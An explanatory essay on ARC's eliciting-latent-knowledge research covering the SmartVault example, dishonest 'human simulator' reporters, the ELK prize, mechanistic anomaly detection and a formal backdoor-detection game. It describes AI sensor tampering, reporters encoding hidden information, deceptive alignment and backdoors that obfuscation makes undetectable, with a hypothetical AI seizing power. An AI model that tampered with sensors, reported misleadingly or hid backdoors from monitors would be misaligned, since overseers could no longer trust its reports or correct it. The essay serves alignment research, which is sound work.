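# Eliciting Latent Knowledge in the Worst Case: Is It Solvable, or Too Pessimistic a Target?

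## The problem, and why ARC wants a solution that always works

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that learns to predict the world can learn facts its users can't check. ELK is the problem of training it to report those facts honestly when asked. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano leads, posed the problem in December 2021 in the report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

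The three set an unusually demanding goal, which was to find a training method that gets a model to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard algorithm for training neural networks. This goal is called worst-case ELK. Other researchers pursue average-case ELK, also called empirical ELK, which requires only methods that work on the models developers actually train, as tested by experiment.

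### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that no human knows how to combine them, so an AI runs it. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage this model rates highest.

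Some of those plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or rig the camera to keep showing a diamond. Human raters can't tell this sensor tampering from success, because the footage looks the same and the actions are too complicated to follow. The search can select tampering even though nobody set out to build a deceptive machine, because it ranks plans by how the footage looks.

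More cameras would help, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* supports adding them. But a clever enough plan might defeat any number of cameras, and the diamond's owner would be in an arms race with their own security system. Refusing to build such systems isn't dependable either, because somebody will probably build one if they work well.

ARC is hopeful because the predictor forecasts the footage correctly. To forecast that a camera rigged by a thief will show a diamond, the predictor has to represent the rigging somewhere in its computation, and in that sense it "knows" about it. If the raters could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

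### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter would answer such questions. It is a second output attached to the predictor, with access to the predictor's internal computation, and it answers in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, where the AI running the vault is weak enough that humans can follow its plans and spot its attempts at tampering. Humans answer questions about what happened, and developers train the reporter on those answers, hoping that it stays honest in the hard cases.

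To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and probabilities describe how strongly. The predictor might have a variable for what sits at each point in space, while the human has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack".

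One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables, sets the human's variable to match, and answers from that. Another, the human simulator, ignores most of what the predictor has inferred and computes what a human would conclude from the footage and the actions alone.

Now compare the two on the training set. Each label is whatever a human concluded from the footage and the actions. The human simulator computes exactly that, so it matches every label by construction. The direct translator computes what the predictor holds to be true. But the developers kept only cases in which humans can see what happened, so in those cases the human's conclusion is the truth, and a good predictor has the truth as well. The direct translator therefore matches every label too. The two reporters have identical loss (the error score that training pushes down),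 and nothing in the data favours one over the other. Here are their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?":

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photo over the lens | An obvious photo | No | No |
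| A thief takes it and rigs the camera undetectably | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which humans would label wrongly. Collecting more easy cases doesn't help, because the reporters agree on every case humans get right. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator loses points for answering correctly. ARC mostly sets labelling errors aside because it considers the problem hard enough without them.

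Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned this argument into a theorem. If whoever grades the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it, a training strategy with no preference among equally capable models may produce one that simulates the grader. They also prove that if the grader's training mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable model simulates the grader. Their proofs assume that humans and AI describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even without ontology mismatch, a difference between the model's concepts and those humans use. The theorem does not rule out strategies that look inside the model and prefer one reporter for its structure.

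### The builder-breaker game

ARC works on the problem through a game with two roles, often played by the same person. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor might reason and how humans might answer questions. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can challenge the case by asking for details and showing that they contradict each other. If the builder can't show this, they need a new strategy.

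The breaker defeated the easy-questions strategy in one round. In the next round, the builder has a trusted human run the vault, try to fool the colleagues who are watching, and label the footage herself. If she exploits one of a hundred software flaws in the camera, she knows which one, so her label is right where an observer's would be wrong, and a reporter that copies the observer loses points. The breaker replies with a better simulator, which makes the best inferences it can from everything humans understand and so checks all hundred flaws. This simulator gets her case right but fails when the vault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. Training would not catch that failure, because no human operator would have planned and labelled such an attack.

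The builder might then use AI assistants to teach humans about transistors. The breaker replies that gradient descent may find useful knowledge far more efficiently than any process that has to keep humans informed. For instance, a future protein-folding model could well need much less compute to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Assistants good enough to teach humans what the vault's AI knows might need far more compute than that AI.

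The breaker never has to show that a case is likely. Christiano and colleagues agree that no real model will reason with one tidy Bayes net. They use the case anyway because a predictor might work like that, and if it does, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail".

A counterexample can be improbable, but it can't contradict known facts. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, the post that lays out the approach, describes an early failure story about an AI that simulates the world at the level of atoms. The story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. He dropped that version, then found that the same failure came back with a model that was merely lower-level or stranger than a human's. In practice the line is a little blurry, because some counterexamples are ruled out by a judgement about what training tends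 to produce. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* excludes a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana", on the grounds that realistic training would probably weed it out.

### What would count as a solution

ARC starts with an ordinary model that has no provision for honesty, which it calls the unaligned benchmark. The builder may change this model's architecture and training so that it can also answer questions. The new model must take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do about as well at the original task when nobody asks it anything. When asked a question, it must never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer.

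ARC limits how much a solution can cost because AI developers compete. If honesty made a model many times more expensive, developers who did without it would have an advantage, and the method might go unused where it mattered most. The limits also rule out an otherwise easy solution, as the round about AI assistants showed.

The word "unambiguously" makes the task easier, because hard borderline cases don't count against a method. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and judges each counterexample on its details. The question must concern something concrete, the model must understand how humans use the words, and its good predictions must depend on some feature of its computation that tracks the fact. A reporter needn't settle whether a strawberry that an AI assembled from scratch is really a strawberry, but it must not say that a chair has been there all along when someone has swapped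 it for a lookalike. Christiano and colleagues think this narrow version may be enough for safety, since things have already gone wrong if it has become debatable whether people are alive and well.

### Why ARC aims at the worst case

ARC wants a solution that always works mainly because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart its overseers could work well up to human level and stop working soon afterwards. The failure might be hard to study in advance, and clear warnings might come only when the danger was close. If AI were progressing quickly by then, developers would have little time to invent a replacement. A method that works however far they scale their models would remove this worry.

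Some warning signs have appeared in the five years since 2021, but they haven't changed Christiano's mind. In *Returning to ARC*, which announces his return as ARC's executive director, Christiano (2026) writes that current systems are not aligned with human intent. He adds that recent evidence makes it look more likely that models will keep seeking reward and just get better at avoiding penalties. He doubts that watching methods fail will show anyone how to fix them. This argument differs from the 2021 one and depends less on warnings coming late.

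ARC also argues that the worst-case target, though harder to reach, may be easier to work on. It usually takes less effort to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one, and they can use toy cases, since a method that always works has to work in those too. They can also study problems that need more capable models than anyone has yet built. Researchers can use counterexamples to find out when they are wrong, as mathematicians use proofs and empirical scientists use experiments.

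A strict target also narrows the search, because most ideas fail quickly. Christiano and colleagues say this holds if there is any way to win the game. If there is none, a strict target rules out every method, including ones that would have worked well on real models. The Alignment Research Center concedes on its website that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models, but accepts this in order to consider many ideas quickly.

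By ARC's account, a solution to worst-case ELK would be very valuable. Suppose the best way to train very intelligent systems were to reward them for baking delicious cakes. Such a system might eventually seize power and force everyone to rate its cakes ten out of ten. ARC hopes that solving worst-case ELK would let developers use the system's knowledge of the world to judge whether people in a predicted future are really safe, and reward a new system on that basis. ARC calls this plan rough, and several steps besides ELK are also unsolved.

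### The odds, and what they are odds of

In the ELK report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to change the whole picture. His co-authors held different views. In *My research methodology*, he had given a 25–50% chance of achieving the broader goal of an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story, and attributed his optimism to a "soup of optimistic intuitions". One of these was that problems in theoretical computer science and mathematics tend to have either a solution or a clear explanation of why there isn't one. He also guessed that there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

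None of these numbers measures how likely a real model is to become a human simulator. ARC uses worst-case thinking as a research method, not as a prediction. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" takes seriously the possibility that the problem will be easy and the baseline strategy will work. In the comments under his 2021 post, Christiano told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, that he gave "winging it" a much better chance than Yudkowsky did of working long enough for early AI systems to change the situation.

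His 2026 forecast fits that. In *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and he presents ARC as a backup plan for that case. By "break down" he means, according to his comment on the post, that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The earlier 50% was the chance that a solution exists, regardless of who finds it or when, so the 10% doesn't revise it.

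### What the work is worth without a solution

The research was at least as likely to fail as to succeed, so ARC needed a case for it that didn't depend on success. One reason is that if experimenters know exactly where a training strategy could break, they know what to measure. Failed proposals also provide partial methods that developers could combine or adopt quickly if their usual ones stopped working. And understanding ELK helps in judging how far to trust other approaches, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge.

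A clear failure would also be useful. Christiano wrote in 2021 that if every algorithm seems doomed, he tries to combine the failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second way of winning. Such an account would show which assumptions about real models any working method has to rely on.

By December 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a new plan for ELK, based on finding explanations for a model's behaviour. This plan led to mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that arise by a different mechanism than in training. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano said he had no strong argument that such explanations can always be found efficiently, and no convincing counterexample. If that step failed and the rest worked, he expected "consolation prizes", including search algorithms that do well in practice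 and a precise goal for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He also responded to the suspicion that ARC was only moving the hard part of alignment from one subproblem to another, arguing that a well-posed search problem is an advance on a philosophical puzzle, even if the search turns out to be intractable.

In the same post he wrote that decisive solutions, meaning ones with proofs from robust assumptions about machine learning, made up a minority of ARC's total expected impact. He still thought that aiming for them was worthwhile because it kept the research healthy and quick. If a decisive solution were clearly impossible, he thought ARC should change how it works, and he would see that as a major reason to shift towards experiments.

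## Are the counterexamples realistic?

According to Christiano and colleagues, people who expect alignment to work out in practice tend to hold one of two beliefs about ELK. Some think it will be easy however intelligent AI becomes. They expect that reporters trained on questions humans can answer will stay honest on questions humans can't, or that some other practical method will work, and that the difficult kinds of predictor ARC describes will never arise. Others accept that ELK will be a problem for superintelligent AI but think developers can manage without solving it. Developers would train only weaker AIs, using methods such as debate that break tasks into pieces humans can understand. Those AIs would then help find a lasting solution, perhaps by solving alignment themselves.

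The three had met nobody who thought ELK would be a real problem and was content never to solve it. If it were a real problem and stayed unsolved, humans could not tell whether a complicated factory their AIs were building in Tanzania made killer drones. So the dispute is about whether developers will build models like those in the counterexamples, and if so, how soon.

### How a complexity penalty fails

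Easy questions give the direct translator and the human simulator the same loss, so developers need some other reason for training to prefer the translator. Simplicity is a natural candidate. The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, including how all the concepts relate to one another. The direct translator only has to specify where each concept sits in the predictor. Developers could therefore train the reporter to minimise

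question-answering loss + λ × complexity,

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Since both reporters answer every training question correctly, the first term is the same for both, and training favours whichever reporter is simpler.

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Suppose the predictor reasons in low-level physics, and someone asks how many people are in the room. The direct translator has to build the concept of a person out of the predictor's variables, and it becomes more complex with each layer of physics between those variables and the concept. The human simulator's complexity doesn't change, because it depends only on the human's model.

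Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human simulator always has a complexity of 1,000 units. The direct translator has a complexity of 150 units if the predictor uses human concepts, plus 250 for each layer between those concepts and the predictor's own.

| What the predictor reasons in | Layers | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human concepts | 0 | 150 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
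| Rigid bodies | 1 | 400 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 2 | 650 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 3 | 900 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| Fields | 4 | 1,150 | 1,000 | Human simulator |

The two totals are equal at (1,000 − 150) / 250 = 3.4 layers. Developers who moved from an atom-level predictor to a field-level one would get a dishonest reporter that still scored perfectly on the training questions.

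The builder can push the crossing point back by training a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator that only counts people needs only a few concepts, while a simulator still needs the whole human model. If this cut the translator's complexity to 30 units plus 50 per layer, it would not match the simulator's until 19.4 layers. Christiano and colleagues answer that they see no obvious upper bound on the translator's complexity, so a big enough predictor still defeats the penalty. But they admit that the layers-of-physics example "isn't particularly realistic" and that nobody could extend it forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. If physics had fewer than 20 layers, the narrow reporter would be safe from this particular failure.

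Whether the counterexample is realistic therefore depends on how quickly translation gets harder and how far real predictors move away from human concepts. The first group of optimists is betting that the crossing point lies beyond any model anyone will build. The second group only needs it to lie beyond the models that could help with alignment.

### Bayes nets and messier minds

Christiano and colleagues at ARC agree with the common objection that real neural networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets, but they think realistic predictors are still likely to use something like Bayes-net inference alongside heuristics and other methods. They tried several other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them. They also find it odd that a reporter could work for realistic predictors but fail in this simple case, since nothing about a Bayes net seems to force a reporter to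 lie.

That last reply works less well for the complexity penalty. A method that fails only above a certain size can easily work on every real model and still fail on an enormous hypothetical one. Christiano and colleagues accept something close to this in a footnote. They describe, as a caricature, a method that works on tidy Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters and on messy AIs with up to a trillion, because most of a messy AI's parameters don't belong to a single model of the world. Raising the size at which the method fails a thousandfold doesn't solve worst-case ELK, but it might be enough for the second group of optimists.

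ARC also thinks a deep mismatch about physics is unlikely. If one did occur, it might be relatively easy to deal with. Humans could learn the new physics by tracking how it produces familiar objects, possibly faster than gradient descent could, and a suitable penalty might pick out the right translation. A mismatch could also arise if an AI forecast society from alien principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual believes or wants.

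Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than a human's and may not look like concepts at all. A model might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or use a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. In 2021, they pointed out that people who looked inside large language models could recognise only some of the computation. Christiano and colleagues still thought it possible that these models mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet.

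This leaves a gap in ARC's case. ARC doesn't expect to see the kind of mismatch where anyone can follow, layer by layer, how translation gets harder. It worries most about messy mismatches, and for those it has a plausible case that translation could be complicated but no comparable account of how the difficulty would grow. ARC also doesn't claim to know that messy mismatches will occur, since it finds the optimistic stories in which AI thinks in familiar ways plausible too.

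### Would an AI share human concepts?

Even if no method for ELK works in general, ELK could still be solvable in practice if the concepts in real models stay close enough to human ones that the translator needs little compute. Alternatively, AI assistants might speed up human science so much that people could learn whatever the model knows at little extra cost. ELK would then be more a way to save money than a necessity.

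The best-known argument for shared concepts is alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which he discussed in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). It holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to both humans and AI systems. A diamond contains a vast number of atoms, but someone across the room needs only its position, its shape and a few other properties to predict how it will affect them. A predictor that summarised the world in this way would have something close to the human concept of a diamond.

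Whether a summary counts as natural may depend on which variables one starts with, as critics have argued. A comment headed *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* replies that physics strongly favors one choice of variables, because causes act locally. Nothing in an agent's experience would lead it to treat five distant patches of space as a single variable. This makes wildly scrambled concepts less likely, but a model could still divide the world into sensible local pieces and group them differently than humans do.

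Wentworth himself isn't certain of the hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky is basically right where the two disagree about natural abstraction. Even if the hypothesis holds for today's models, it might not hold for much stronger ones. Summaries are useful because computation is limited, and a predictor with enough computation could do better by simulating the air molecules. Human concepts would have to remain the best available even for models powerful enough to be dangerous.

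Language models learn from text full of human concepts, but a model can use the word "diamond" correctly while computing its predictions in some quite different way. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a cleaner test because any human concepts inside it can't have come from copying humans. The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath says that the relation between AI and human ontologies partly motivated him to study it. His work examines how AlphaZero's network encodes human concepts, and also searches its activations without starting from a list of those concepts.

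This kind of evidence bears only partly on the first optimists' belief. Finding a human concept in a network shows that translation is possible for that concept, but not how much of the network's skill comes from things humans have no word for, which are what the vault's AI would exploit. Finding that different AI models grow more alike as they improve wouldn't be enough either, because they might be converging on concepts that humans lack. Even if larger models came to resemble humans more closely, that trend could reverse before models became powerful enough for ELK to matter.

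### When an unlikely failure matters

If the bad cases are rare, whether they matter depends on why we are assuming the worst. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often confuse different reasons for doing so. If something is optimising against you, rare failures matter because it will look for them. But gradient descent isn't selecting for dangerous models. If only a few of the models it might produce are dangerous, Shlegeris writes, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

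Both situations occur in the SmartVault. The search over plans selects for tampering that fools the reporter, and an exchange in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* shows why such tampering is a concern even if it is rare. One commenter proposed comparing states in the AI's model with states in the human's model by how much their predictions about the sensors differ, and raising an alarm when an AI state is far from every human state. The reply described a plan that connects the camera to a box that simulates whatever the human expects to see. The predictions would match perfectly, so the alarm would not go off.

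The commenter objected that a planner would have little reason to look for such a narrow and improbable route. According to the reply, real success gets harder as tasks grow more ambitious, while faking it stays about equally hard, so a strong enough search would eventually select the fake.

Nothing comparable pushes gradient descent towards a predictor that reasons in fields. If gradient descent does produce one, the complexity penalty will favour the human simulator, but the risk to a real project depends on how often it produces one. The builder-breaker game can't be used to estimate that frequency, because any coherent failure defeats a strategy, however improbable the failure is. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to rank methods by how much they reduce risk.

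ARC's rule fits better with another of Shlegeris's reasons, which he illustrates with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, even though usually nobody does, because a scheme that withstands constant spying also works under easier conditions. On this view, a counterexample can be far-fetched and still count. But this defence works only if the problem is still solvable under the pessimistic assumptions.

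### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal could win a prize if ARC thought it got past every counterexample listed so far, even if it didn't solve ELK. ARC grouped about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexamples against them. The worst-case problem was still open when the contest ended.

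The results do show how elaborate a counterexample the breaker needed. Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. They hoped that honest answers would carry the most usable information. But a reporter could hide information for the second AI in its choice of words. ARC thought reporters could essentially always do this, so it gave proposals that failed this way only an honourable mention.

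Better versions restricted the wording and required consistent answers. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could keep its answers consistent while encoding information in invented details that the footage neither confirms nor rules out. In the simplest version, it might make up events on the dark side of the moon. ARC called this a substantive extra pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

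Sam Marks proposed penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers can change just as abruptly.

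Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and others proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it keeps enough information to answer questions but not enough to reveal what a human would believe. ARC replied that the best possible compression would use a human simulator, though it wasn't sure anyone could compute that compression. It expected that the best compressor in practice would use direct translation in some places and human imitation in others.

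The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already considered approaches similar to most of the submissions, and the proposals resembled one another more than it had expected. ARC also published counterexamples to ideas from other researchers, including Rohin Shah and Ramana Kumar. This is evidence that worst-case ELK is hard. It is weaker evidence about whether the winning methods would fail on a real model, because ARC found counterexamples to several of them only by adding assumptions it recognised as pessimistic. Before the contest, Christiano and colleagues had themselves written that it was no longer clear whether ELK contained any fundamental difficulty, as opposed to many technical ones.

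### Is ARC pessimistic enough?

Other critics think ARC's failure stories leave out the worst dangers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, argued in 2022 that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend far beyond its training. They might also grow through something other than gradient descent, much as human technology accumulated through culture rather than genes. A reporter that had tracked the AI's concepts until then could lose track of them just when its answers mattered most.

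Christiano replied that ARC does consider such mechanisms, including models that search for new strategies internally and models that redesign their own thinking. He thought some of them posed real problems but saw none that ruled out ARC's approach, and he asked for a specific computation that would defeat it. A rejoinder in the same discussion was that describing one may itself be the hard part, so researchers who work only on failures they can describe will miss others. Christiano had a fair point that a builder can't fix a vaguely described danger. But the rejoinder identifies a real gap, because a method that survives every known counterexample could still fail on an unknown one.

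ARC's restriction to unambiguous questions has also drawn criticism. In the comments on ARC's announcement, Charlie Steiner doubted that a property such as being "the same diamond" lies entirely in the outside world, because it depends partly on how humans think about diamonds, and a powerful optimiser might find cases where that matters. When Ramana Kumar pressed a related point, ARC conceded that it had no precise definition of an unambiguous question, but argued that in some cases the diamond has clearly stayed or gone, even though no human could find out which. Such cases are enough to show that a method fails, but a developer relying on a finished method would also need to know which questions it covers.

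The post *Is ELK enough?*, which came out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, goes further and describes a clear case that a perfect direct translator would get wrong. In this case, a plan feeds every sensor a permanent simulation of an undisturbed vault. A predictor that only has to forecast the sensors no longer needs to track the real diamond, so it might reuse its diamond variable for the simulated one to save computation. The direct translator would then report that the diamond is in the vault, whatever had happened to the real one.

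The humans could expose this plan by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. But another plan might involve building a smarter AI whose actions the predictor can't foresee, though it can predict that the footage will look normal. The humans would then need to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors, and other cases may call for more questions. The post presents such predictors only as possible and efficient, not as likely, but that is enough for a counterexample under ARC's rules.

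One commenter objected that ELK is meant to reveal only what the AI knows, and that an AI can't carry out a betrayal using information it doesn't have. The answer was that the planner choosing the actions might know things that the predictor doesn't. The commenter had pictured a design in which the planner and predictor share most of their computation, so the reporter can also draw on what the planner knows. The post's author agreed that the examples wouldn't apply to such a design, but noted that the ELK report doesn't require one.

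## Can a method that works in every case exist?

The strategies in the 2021 ELK report were all attempts to define a loss that would be lowest for an honest reporter. ARC's plan in late 2022 was mechanistic anomaly detection, in which developers would only have to find out whether the predictor's forecast of a visible diamond arises for the usual reason. They would not have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

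### The usual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes that developers begin with cases in which the cameras show the diamond because it really is in the vault. The predicted footage in these cases is regular, since several cameras show the same object from different angles and it hardly changes from one frame to the next. The developers would look for an explanation of how the model's weights produce this regularity. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

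Now suppose a new plan lets a robber swap the diamond for a replica between two frames, and the predictor still forecasts a diamond on camera. The picture is as steady as before, even though the atoms in front of the camera were not stable. A different mechanism, meaning a different chain of internal computation, has produced the forecast, so the old explanation no longer accounts for the picture and the system raises an alarm. This doesn't require anyone to know the trick in advance. An algorithm would apply the explanation, so nobody has to understand it either.

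ARC hoped that the same method would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. But ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible under any plan.

### Telling mechanisms apart

Anomaly detection can work in every case only if an efficient algorithm can always distinguish the usual mechanism from the others. Christiano examined this assumption in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. ARC's "plan A" was the conjecture that whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same output, an efficient algorithm can identify which one is at work on a given input.

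If the conjecture is false, the problem extends well beyond anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that even perfect labels for every case could not produce an honest reporter if no efficient computation can separate real diamonds from fakes. An honest reporter would get a perfect score, but gradient descent couldn't find such a reporter. Interpretability would face the same obstacle, and debate might yield only systems too weak to compete.

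Christiano's best illustration comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a, called the base, and raising it to the power n. If dividing the result by n leaves the remainder a, n passes. Every prime passes for every base. Most composite numbers soon fail as different bases are tried, but a few, known as Carmichael numbers, also pass for every base.

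The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every base if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself, but 561 meets it only because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

A stronger test, Rabin–Miller, does tell them apart. If n is prime and the square of some number leaves the remainder 1, then the number itself must leave the remainder 1 or n − 1. For 561 with base 2, one can start from 2^560 and keep halving the exponent, so that each power in the table is the square of the one below it:

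| Power | Remainder on division by 561 | Possible remainders if 561 were prime |
|---|---|---|
| 2^560 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^280 | 1 | 1 or 560 |
| 2^140 | 67 | 1 or 560 |

Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the number 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1 modulo 561, so 561 is composite.

Suppose an AI searches for large primes with some further property, using the Fermat test as its only check. If the property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a forecast of smiling human faces on camera, primes correspond to happy humans, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampered sensors. A search for plans that lead to smiling faces could therefore select tampering, and nothing in the predictor would distinguish it from plans that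 make humans happy.

It would be odd to say that such a predictor knew about the tampering. ELK covers only what a model knows, so one could argue that it had not failed. Christiano does not find this reassuring, because the AI would still disempower humanity.

Efficient tests for primes exist, so the example does not refute the conjecture. Christiano knew of no clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked a known efficient way to tell them apart. But the example suggests that such a method can exist and still be hard to find. People had the Fermat test for many years before they had a robust one, and Christiano saw no obvious way to turn the weaker test into a stronger one automatically. Developers whose model had learned the equivalent of the Fermat test might be stuck in the same way.

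He gave maybe a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. He thought a claim about every possible circuit was too sweeping to be likely. The lack of counterexamples didn't reassure him much, since nobody could say precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct. His 50% estimate from 2021 still applies to the broader question of whether some worst-case solution exists, because sensor tampering may have special features that a method could use even if mechanisms can't be told apart in general.

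Christiano sketched some fallbacks. Developers could harden the sensors until tampering was more difficult than doing the task honestly. He found this scary because the most capable AIs would in a strong sense "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. A less demanding goal is to make the sensors robust enough that nobody could tamper with them by accident. Any system that proposed tampering would then be doing so deliberately, and developers might detect that intent even if the predictor couldn't tell the outcomes apart. He also suggested defining what it means for an AI to know what is going on, designing a method that works for every AI that meets the definition, and then checking whether a given AI does. If that check relied on experiments, the guarantee would depend on how reliable they were.

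### A game with backdoors

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns a related problem, detecting backdoors, into a formal game. A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behaviour on a secret trigger and leaves it almost the same everywhere else. In the game, an attacker picks a function f that answers yes or no. The trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker builds a second function f* that gives the opposite answer to f on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. A defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, can inspect the whole function, and must say which pair it received.

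If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best chance of winning that it can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε)).

Here d is the VC dimension, which governs how many examples are needed to learn a function of the given kind, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". If d is a million, the defender wins reliably when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect function's answers and has them vote on the input being checked. Most samples contain none of the altered inputs, so the vote usually recovers the original answer. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the defender rejects the input.

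An efficient defender, one that runs in polynomial time, can do much worse. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Their attacker uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that no efficient observer can tell it from a scrambled version of another program with the same behaviour. The attacker takes a function that looks random to anyone without a secret key, removes from the key whatever would reveal the function's output on the trigger, writes in the wrong output for that input, and scrambles the result. An efficient defender does only negligibly better than random guessing, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

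As with the primes, there is a way to tell the mechanisms apart, which is to compare each input with the trigger. But the defender can't find the trigger in the scrambled circuit.

Some functions are much easier to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer by checking input bits one at a time. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can reject any input that follows an unusually long path through the tree, which takes no longer than running the tree once. ARC would like more defences of this kind, which use the mechanism behind an answer and don't rely on training new models. But they can be hard to design. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that misbehaves on a single input. Every combination of signals at every gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so a defender who looked for unusual activity gate by gate would find nothing.

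The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* also warns that the defender's successes may not apply to deceptive models. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model would use its own reasoning to decide when to misbehave. New models trained to imitate it might become deceptive for the same reasons, and the voting strategy would then lose its advantage.

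### Finished weights and the training behind them

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the scrambled circuit. But researchers still understand little of what happens inside most trained networks, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats a looser kind of obfuscation as a possible problem in practice. It hopes developers can use more than the finished network. In the backdoor game, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily spot the trigger. Developers have no such key, but they can observe all of training and might record each structure as it forms in the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) describes this kind of monitoring as necessary for probes that remain reliable against an adversary.

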